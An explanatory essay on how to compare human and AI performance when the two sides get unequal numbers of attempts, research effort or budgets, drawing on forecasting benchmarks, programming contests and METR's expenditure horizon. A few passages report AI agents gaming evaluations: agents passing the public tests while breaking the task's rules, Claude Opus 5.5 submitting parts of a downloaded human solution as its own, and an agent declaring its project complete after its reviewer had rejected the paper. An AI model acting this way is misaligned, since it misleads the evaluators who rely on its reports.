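Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the bill's true chance of passing is 70%, even a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average rather than zero, because the bill fails three times in ten. An error of e adds e² to that average, so a forecaster who says 50% or 90% averages 0.25.

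### Why an average beats its members

Some forecasters guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels part of these errors. Suppose k forecasters are equally skilled and none leans consistently in one direction. Let v be the variance of each one's error, meaning the average squared miss, and let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

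v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The formula comes from adding k variances of size v to k(k − 1) covariances of size rv and dividing the sum by k².

The variance is v for one forecaster and v × 6.5/12, or 0.54v, for the mean of twelve forecasters with r = 0.5. If each person typically misses the bill's true chance by 20 points, v is 0.04, so one forecaster averages 0.25 and the mean of twelve averages 0.232. A study that compared the mean of the twelve with a thirteenth person's forecast would report a lead of 0.018, even though all thirteen people are equally good.

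Most of this gain comes from the first few forecasters. At r = 0.5, the variance can't fall below 0.5v however many people join, and twelve forecasters achieve 92% of the possible reduction. The correlation between errors matters more than the number of forecasters. If five runs of the same model make errors that correlate at 0.9, averaging them removes only 8% of the variance. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites earlier research in which a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member was often modest.

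Averaging differs from picking the best of several attempts, because nobody has to know which forecast is right.

### What each side can spend on a question

| Budget | Who usually has more |
|---|---|
| Forecasts averaged | People in older tests, which often set one model against a crowd. Many recent AI systems average too. |
| Time | People by the clock, since they may have days. An AI reads far more per minute. |
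| Searches | AI systems built for forecasting. People have more when the model can't search the web. |
| Updates | People, who can often revise until a question closes, while many tests ask the AI only once. |
| Latest information | Whoever forecasts last. Without search, a model knows nothing after its training data ends. |

Time is especially hard to compare. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of de Neufville's research and analysis in half an hour. To answer one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents. If the estimate is even roughly right, a person with three days can't do more research than a bot with 90 minutes.

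### Two tests from 2024

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts from twelve language models with those of a human crowd on 31 questions from a tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. They asked each model three times, starting within 48 hours of a question opening, and took the median of all the answers. They compared this with the median human forecast at about the same time. The tournament had 925 human forecasters, who could choose which questions to answer.

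The AI crowd scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.85). An equivalence test found the two crowds equivalent to within 0.081, but that margin is wide enough to include an AI crowd with a true score of 0.27, which is worse than always answering 50%.

The twelve models had a mean individual score of 0.23, and pooling their forecasts improved on that by about 0.03. But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the pooled forecast. That may be luck, since there were only 31 questions, though it may also reflect unequal skill. The averaging formula assumes that all forecasters are equally good, and when they aren't, weak ones can make the pooled forecast worse than a strong forecaster's own.

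In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models the human median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. An AI that has seen a crowd's forecast therefore draws on many people's research, even if it submits only one number.

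Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, 2024) had the AI do more research before forecasting. Their system broke each question into sub-questions, searched for news, discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest. It then produced several forecasts and combined them with a trimmed mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

They also controlled the cutoff date for information. The system forecast each question at up to five dates, using only news published by then. For a question open for 70 days, which was about the average, these dates fall near days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. Spacing the dates back from the day each question was settled would have leaked the answer, because when a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, an early settlement means that it happened.

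On 914 questions, the best model without search, GPT-4, scored 0.208, the full system 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149, where lower is better. The system closed about half the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd, but we can't attribute all of that improvement to search because the researchers had also improved the prompts and trained a model for forecasting. Pooling the models' unassisted forecasts gave 0.208, no better than GPT-4 alone.

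### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. The test's human benchmark is a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench's 2024 Brier scores as 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best model.

The 2024 comparison favoured the humans because it set a single model against the median of many superforecasters. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made this objection and proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. The gap of 0.040 includes whatever the superforecasters gained from pooling their forecasts, an amount that depends on how correlated their errors were. Showing the model a crowd forecast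 improved its score to 0.122, closing about a third of the gap.

By July 2026 the best AI entrants were also pooling forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. It generates sub-questions and searches, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning and produce a final answer. The institute could not distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the superforecaster median (one-sided p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (p-values of about 0.15).

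ForecastBench now reports a difficulty-adjusted index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecaster median still ranked first overall in early July, with 69.3. The institute says that the 95% confidence intervals of many submissions overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

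The result depends on the kind of question. ForecastBench generates some questions from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics, and takes others from prediction platforms. The institute notes that language models may have an advantage on the database questions, where looking up a lot of data helps. On the platform questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters were well ahead in the spring, with a Brier score of about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

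But forecasters on these platform questions also receive a market price, which already pools other people's judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether forecasters had beaten that price. Of the 527 tested as of 11 August 2026, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. Much of both leaders' accuracy may therefore come from the same crowd's judgement.

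The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

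### Bots against professionals

Metaculus comes closer to a matched comparison. In its recurring contests, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same new questions as a team of ten bots. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared ones.

If an event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

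100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 70%, and the event happened, the bots score −15.4. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the Pros did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the results for the first five seasons, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives those for the sixth.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
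|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The latest contests are therefore close, but they don't establish equality, because the summer interval includes a Pro lead of more than 6 points.

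Each side has ten members, but the time and work behind their forecasts differ. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides had information up to about the same time. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. But a single bot's forecast may combine many. Metaculus's in-house bots forecast each question five times and pool the answers. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined multiple runs.

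These differences affect the individual rankings even more. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each could draw on the other nine's research. The individual rankings therefore measure neither a person working alone nor a single model run.

Open tournaments can favour AI because a bot can easily answer every question. Most people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup answered far fewer. An in-house bot based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that it also ranked 33rd among the 54 participants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, in the lower half. Everyone ahead of the bot must have belonged to this smaller group, so its high overall rank is probably due largely to output volume.

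Newer bots have done better. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, whose collaborators came third in the spring, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that bots are as good as humans.

How forecasters enter their answers can also affect their scores. On numeric questions, bots submit a probability distribution through a program, while people draw theirs by clicking on a screen. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without better insight into the event. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it discovers the problem.

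### How much do more forecasts and more research add?

Metaculus also varied the size of its bot team in the spring. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Pooling added about 2.5 points, and nearly all of that gain came from adding the second bot. The differences among small teams are too noisy to identify a best size.

Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The extra bots were weaker than the top ten. If all the bots were equally skilled, averaging 274 forecasts should beat averaging ten. A study that pools every available model could therefore understate what a smaller, better-chosen AI team can do.

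Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and high reasoning effort with the same prompt, and all eight scored higher at high effort (one-sided p = 0.004). Among the models with published scores for both settings, GPT-5.1 gained the most, rising from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question relative to other in-house bots. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 6.2 to 8.9 and GPT-5.2 from 6.5 to 8.6. The eight results aren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions.

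The evidence on search is less clear. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but differed in how they did research, and one did none. The bots with the two best search services scored 3.5 and 3.2, and the interval for the 3.2 score overlapped with that of the bot that did no research. Research may still help, since the intervals were several points wide and a stronger model might make better use of what it finds.

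Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that specialised forecasting systems give an advantage equal to nine months of progress in the underlying models. That figure combines the effects of search, prompts, pooling and anything else the developers add, so we can't use it to work out how much accuracy comes from more effort alone.

### The missing comparison

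None of these tests equalises all three of the number of forecasts, the amount of research and access to other people's judgement. A fuller comparison would give people and AI the same new questions and the same information cutoff. Each participant would first forecast without seeing a market price or anyone else's answer. The researchers would then compare the scores of one person and one model run, then five of each, then ten of each.

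Those three scores would show how quickly each side improves as more forecasts are averaged. If the Pros led by 3 points with one forecast per side but were level with ten per side, the AI's deficit would come from errors in individual runs that averaging largely cancels. If the gap stayed the same, pooling wouldn't explain it. Repeated runs of one model should be counted separately from runs of different models, because their errors are likely to be more correlated.

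Researchers should vary research effort separately. They could give forecasters 30 minutes for half the questions and three days for the other half, and let the AI search and revise for as long as the people do. They would record everyone's active working time as well as the deadline, because a person with three days may spend only an hour on the question. They would also report how many tokens and searches the AI used, because it can read much more than a person in the same time.

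If scores varied as much between questions as they did in the spring, such a study would need about 400 questions, four times as many as the Pros answered, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between two teams. It would also be expensive, since hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

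## How many attempts did the AI get at a coding problem?

An average of ten forecasts uses all ten, but a system that writes ten programs needs only one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an AI has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, even though making more attempts doesn't make it better at programming.

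The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is roughly true when a model starts over each time. It also applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test with probability 0.2 per attempt and can't solve the rest at all. Its average success rate is still 0.1, but it solves only 45% of the problems when given ten attempts at each, because retrying doesn't help with the other half.

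Retries matter most for problems of medium difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, gives three example problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in one attempt. With ten attempts, those chances rise to nearly 100%, 84% and 5%.

### Estimating the chance of success

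Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts *pass@k*. They don't know p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. If p is 0.1 and the researchers test 20 programs, this method gives an average of 57% for ten attempts, when the right answer is 65%. The curve of pass@k against p flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the estimate more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

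Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by generating n programs, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct program. If 2 of 20 programs are correct, (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 24%, of the possible groups of ten contain neither, so the estimate is 76%. The researchers calculate this estimate for each problem, using 200 programs per problem, and average the results.

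### Who picks the right program?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests. This is a form of *best-of-k*, which means making k attempts and keeping the best one. Pass@k in effect uses the test results to choose the attempt, but a real user often doesn't have those results. Someone who uses AI to complete a line of code also wants only one suggestion.

An AI's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. On 164 short Python problems, a version of Codex solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% when only one of 100 attempts had to pass the tests. When the researchers kept only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Selecting an attempt this way, without using the tests, kept about a sixth of the gain from making 100 attempts.

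A programming contestant also must choose what to submit without seeing the hidden tests. The judge then reports whether the program passed, and the contestant can try again. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a wrong submission adds 20 minutes to the team's time for that problem if the team eventually solves it. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, allows 50 submissions per problem and gives marks for parts of a problem, called subtasks.

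An AI's contest result depends on how many programs it wrote and how many it submitted. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) account for both numbers with n@k, the share of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k programs. Pass@k is the special case in which the system may submit all k programs.

### A million programs, ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem. It discarded about 99% of them because they failed the example tests printed in the problem. It then grouped the remaining programs that gave the same outputs and submitted at most ten, one from each group, starting with the largest group. Wrong programs can fail in many ways, while correct ones tend to give the same outputs, so programs in a large group are more likely to be correct.

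With ten submissions, the best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it chose from 1,000 programs, 26.2% from 10,000, 31.8% from 100,000 and 34.2% from a million. No contestant could write even 1,000 programs in three hours. But people also produce programs they don't submit, because they draft and debug a program many times before submitting it.

Li and colleagues also simulated entering AlphaCode in ten contests on Codeforces, a popular competition website. They limited it to ten submissions per problem, a rule Codeforces doesn't have. AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% on average and made 2.4 submissions per problem solved. Without the limit, it reached the top 48.8%, even with the usual penalties for wrong answers, but needed 28.8 submissions per problem solved.

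AlphaCode's rank also depended on its hardware, because contestants lose points for taking longer and more processors would have let it submit the same programs sooner. Its average ranking would have been in the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and in the top 77.2% with the largest.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

OpenAI entered its model o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad under the same limits as the contestants, with ten hours for all six problems and 50 submissions per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports o1-ioi's score under three ways of submitting, and the results of a later test of OpenAI's o3 on the same problems. The gold medal threshold was about 360 out of 600.

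| Model | Programs written | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50, chosen at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50, chosen by a ranking system | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 1,024 per problem | 50, those with the most reasoning | 396 |

Under the contest's rules, the model scored 213, at the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions, 200 times as many, it would have won gold, so it could write good enough programs but often couldn't tell which ones they were. Reporting only the gold-medal result would have overstated how well the model did under the contest's rules.

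Choosing better among candidate programs also helped on Codeforces. In simulated contests, the additional training that turned OpenAI's o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating from 1673 to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it further, to 2092.

The o3 result is harder to attribute to the number of attempts. o3 beat o1-ioi's unrestricted score with only 50 submissions, chosen from far fewer programs. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one, so some of the selection happened within each attempt. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, but says the model's training data ended before the contest took place.

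Other developers have since reached gold-medal scores with similar methods. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes submitting programs from each group in turn, with the longest reasoning first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allowed up to 2,000 programs per subtask, in 50 rounds of 40, and scored 439.28 on the 2025 olympiad, just above the gold cutoff of 438.3. Allowing 5,000 programs raised the score to 507.66.

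### Twelve problems to eleven

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that the system had the same five hours as the teams, received the problems in the same PDF and submitted its programs to a judge that applied the same standards. Each human team had three members who shared one computer.

OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. Any human team could also have made these 20 submissions, but with only one per problem, OpenAI would have solved 11 problems instead of 12. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes in penalties to a human team's time, though penalties matter only when teams have solved the same number of problems.

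According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI disclosed the time limit and the submissions, but not the number of candidates, the number of tokens or the amount of computing used, so it isn't clear how much work went into each submission. The contest gave the AI and the humans the same time limit and submission rules, but didn't control for that work.

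Google's Gemini solved 10 problems under the same time limit, including one that no human team solved. It solved eight of the 10 within 45 minutes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports 10 solved on the same set, with eight taking no more than 100 submissions. A team that needed 100 submissions for a single problem would incur 33 hours of penalty time in a five-hour contest.

### Beating the olympiad winner in 2026

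In August 2026, NVIDIA researchers ran a system on the new olympiad problems before they became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best contestant's score of 498.27 (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics with 3 golds* (2026) gives the same score for the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China.

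The system had the same time limit, 50-submission limit and internet restrictions as the contestants, but the olympiad's organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Nobody matched the number of programs the system wrote to the number the contestants wrote. However, the submission limit means the system could not have won by submitting a huge number of programs, an explanation that would fit o1-ioi's 362 points.

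The researchers tested the general version of their method on the 2025 problems. In each of five rounds, a model writes up to 200 programs, and software picks ten different ones. The judge scores the ten on every subtask, and the model receives those scores before it writes the next batch. Their larger model scored 304 with a single program per problem, 343.9 after one round and 502.0 after five.

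Feedback alone did not produce the last increase, of 158 points, because by the fifth round the model had also written up to 800 more programs and submitted 40 more. When the researchers had the judge score every program in a batch of 200 written independently, and kept the best result for each subtask, the model scored 505. That is about what it scored with five rounds of feedback and 50 submissions.

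Feedback helped less on the 2025 ICPC problems. The larger model went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest this is because the ICPC judge only accepts or rejects a program, which gives the model less information than a score for each subtask would.

Informal comparisons often control for much less. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra spent 12 and a half minutes on a Codeforces problem that only the winner, out of 519 contestants, had solved. The winner finished it 110 minutes into the contest, but contestants had two hours for seven problems, while the AI had just one problem. The winner had spent about 39 minutes on this problem after finishing an easier version of it, so 39 minutes is a better figure to compare with 12 and a half. The testers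 also checked the AI's program themselves instead of submitting it to the official judge.

### Many short tries or one long one?

An AI can spend a fixed budget on many separate attempts in parallel, or on one long serial attempt in which it learns from its earlier mistakes. Suppose the first try has a 10% chance of success and each failure raises the next try's chance by 5 percentage points. At least one of ten successive tries then succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 65% for ten independent tries. But suppose the AI has an even chance of starting with a design that can't work, and never abandons it. Then the serial run succeeds at most half the time, while ten separate runs would almost certainly include one that starts with a better design.

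*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of GPU-hours. In its tasks, an agent tries to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. On six of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each did one run of 12 or 24 hours, two runs of half that length, and four runs of a quarter of that length. The researchers kept the best score from each set of shorter runs.

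| Type of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of the long run's score |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 102.6% |
| Components | 96.9% |
| Complete systems | 77.3% |

The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. In a complete system, a change in one place can create a problem elsewhere, and a short run may end before the agent has dealt with it. Across the whole benchmark, runs on complete systems typically needed 41% of their time to reach 90% of their final score, compared with about 25% for runs on single operations. A quarter-length run on a complete system would therefore often stop too soon.

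Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three of them. The percentages are rough because there were only two tasks of each type, but they agree with the result from Cole and colleagues' engineering tasks, where one full-length run beat the better of two half-length runs.

In the full benchmark, 135 of the 150 runs raised their best score in the second half. The median gain was about 3%, though 33 runs gained more than 10%. RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark that compares agents with human experts, lets agents split a time budget among several runs and keep the best, so its results depend partly on how the researchers split the time.

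Long runs can also get stuck. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) had agents write a fast GPU program for a step in running the language model DeepSeek-V3, and compared the results with a program written by experts. A single Claude Code agent's program reached at most 0.51 times the speed of the experts' program. After repeated errors with the chip's fastest instructions, the agent switched to an easier set and spent the rest of its budget refining a design that could never be fast enough.

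With the same spending on tokens, a changing team of agents reached about 0.75 times the experts' speed. Whenever progress stalled, a supervising agent looked for the cause and then assigned new roles. At one point it had one agent work only on a bug that three teams in a row had failed to fix, while another agent improved the rest of the program. The bug remained, but the program's score rose from 0.34 to 0.49.

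A later team got the difficult instructions working by following an earlier team's advice. Three teams had missed that advice because it was in a separate report, not in their shared notes. A long effort improves on a series of fresh starts only if what the agents learn reaches the next attempt.

Cao and colleagues reported the better of two runs for each side in this test, so it is itself a small best-of-k comparison. They reported both runs in a separate test. With $800 each and the same model, the evolving team scored 0.721 and 0.685, both higher than the 0.602 and 0.598 scored by the better of two specialised rival systems.

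The share of the gain that came from reorganising the team is less certain. The paper gives the speed of a fixed four-agent team as 0.55 in one place and 0.31 in another, and that team ran only once. With a larger budget, the evolving team produced a program 1.21 times as fast as the experts'. That comparison is unmatched because it leaves out the resources the experts used.

### Should cheap retries count?

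One could object that controlling for the number of attempts makes the comparison unfair. If an AI can write 1,000 programs in the time a person writes one, it will also have that advantage at work, and a customer who receives a correct program has no reason to care about the 999 others. People retry too, and they would do it more if it took less effort.

I find this convincing where something reliable can pick out the correct program, as a contest judge does.

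Without such a checker, more attempts also mean more chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If an AI makes 100 independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99%.

Many tests let wrong programs through. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, at least 30% of programs that passed every test were incorrect. They reduced this to 4% by adding tests. In *Infrathon*, agents submitted programs that passed the public tests but broke the task's instructions, and Claude Opus 5.5 once submitted downloaded parts of a human-made solution as its own. A second AI reviewed the code before scoring and rejected these submissions.

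Retries are no longer cheap when a person has to check each attempt. At *GDPval*'s $86 per review, if an AI succeeds one time in ten, reviewing would cost an average of $860 per usable result.

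## Who does better when both sides spend the same money or time?

Some tasks, such as making a program faster, have no single right answer, so both people and AI agents can keep looking for improvements. Researchers can give both sides the same number of hours or dollars and record their progress along the way. In early comparisons of this kind, agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones. In a newer one, the best agent was still ahead when the budget ran out.

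### Thirty-two hours, eight at a time

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compares people and AI agents on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the researchers' own strong solutions.

The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours.

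The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. For humans, this meant four attempts of eight hours each. An agent's 32 hours could be four eight-hour runs or sixteen two-hour runs, and the researchers tried several time limits and agent designs.

The experts' gain between eight and 32 hours therefore doesn't show that people keep improving after a full day's work. Part of the human lead at 32 hours may come from differences between people. If four experts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 but the best score is 0.9. An agent that scores 0.5 on every run gains nothing from three more runs. The change between two and eight hours is better evidence that people used extra time well, because it happened within single attempts.

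### Replicating a research paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on longer tasks. They asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and graded the results against detailed checklists that the papers' authors had helped write. In the main test, agents had up to 12 hours per paper, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%.

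Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person who had got furthest on each paper continued, working part-time for up to three more weeks. The researchers let OpenAI's o1 run for 36 hours. It led at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

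These conditions favoured the people. They had 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended, compared with 36 for o1. Their score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was the average of three. They could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. The extra 12 hours probably mattered least, since o1's average score across the benchmark rose only from 24.4% with 12 hours to 26.0% with 36.

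As in tutoring, offering both sides the same budget doesn't mean that both will use it. In the main test, every model except Claude often stopped early, saying that it had finished or was stuck. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two newer agents that each finished with less than half their budget for AI use spent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper.

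The PaperBench scores are also old. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports scores of 45% to 61% for newer agents on one of the benchmark's papers. The point at which o1 stopped improving is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

### Where two score curves cross

The expenditure horizon turns this pattern into a number. METR defines it as

sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

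where s_A and s_H are again the agent's and the human's score curves. The supremum, or sup, is in effect the largest value in the set, so the horizon is the last budget at which the agent still keeps up.

Suppose spending x thousand dollars on human work improves a program by s_H(x) = 2x points, while spending the same amount on an agent improves it by s_A(x) = 6√x points. For $1,000, the agent gains 6 points and the human gains 2. For $4,000, the agent gains 12 and the human gains 8. The curves cross where 6√x = 2x, so √x = 3 and x = 9. The expenditure horizon is therefore $9,000, where both gain 18 points. For $16,000, the human gains 32 points and the agent gains 24.

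In July 2026, METR set out several other ways to compare the same two curves. In the table, s_H⁻¹(s) is what a human must spend to reach score s, and s_A⁻¹(s) is what the agent must spend to reach it.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenditure horizon | sup{x : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)} | $9,000 | the agent leads at every budget |
| Human-equivalent expenditure | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) at one chosen x | $3,000 for an agent that spends $1,000 | no human has reached the agent's score |
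| Relative cost at a fixed score | s_H⁻¹(s) / s_A⁻¹(s) | 3 at a score of 6 | the agent can't reach the score |
| Expenditure saved | largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | $2,250 | the agent's returns never fall to the human's |

*Human-equivalent expenditure* is what a person would have to spend to match the agent's result. It can be calculated from a single agent budget, but the result depends on which budget is used. At $1,000, a person would have to spend three times as much as the agent to match it, and at $4,000 only one and a half times as much. The measure is also not very informative if human scores rise in steps. If a program scores zero until it works and 10 once it does, every agent score from 1 to 10 corresponds to the same human expenditure.

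*Relative cost at a fixed score* has a similar problem. In the example, human work costs 3 times as much as the agent's at a score of 6, but 0.75 times as much at a score of 24. The ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is a horizontally stretched copy of the other. The measure is especially useful because it still works when the agent is ahead at every level of spending.

*Expenditure saved* assumes that a manager starts with the agent and switches to a human once the next dollar would gain more if spent on the human. In the example, this happens after $2,250. By then the agent has gained 9 points. A human would have needed $4,500 to gain as many, so the saving is $2,250. The calculation also assumes that the human can continue from where the agent left off at the usual rate.

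Small errors can also change the expenditure horizon a lot. If human work gained 1.8 points per $1,000 instead of 2, a 10% drop, the horizon would rise by 23% to about $11,100. The horizon is even more sensitive to errors when the two curves have similar slopes near where they cross.

METR suggests that the curves cross because an agent may be able to find only some kinds of improvement. If an agent beats a human for $1,000, a second $1,000 run would then mostly find the same improvements, so it wouldn't double the gain. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a short note, makes the stronger claim that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

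If that is right, agents can be valuable even when companies spend little on them. For example, if 1% more spending on an agent raises the value of its work by only 0.1%, a company maximizing value after costs should stop when its spending reaches a tenth of what the work is worth. Spending as much on the agent as on a human would then waste most of the money.

### The price of a 1% speed-up

METR tried out the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

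To estimate the cost of human work, METR asked two leading contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. The six took 142 hours and produced a total improvement of 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates to match the contributors' reports. The result was around 16 hours for each 1% improvement since early 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

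This figure is probably too low, as METR acknowledges. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours per record that the interviews counted. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these were only about $300 a record.

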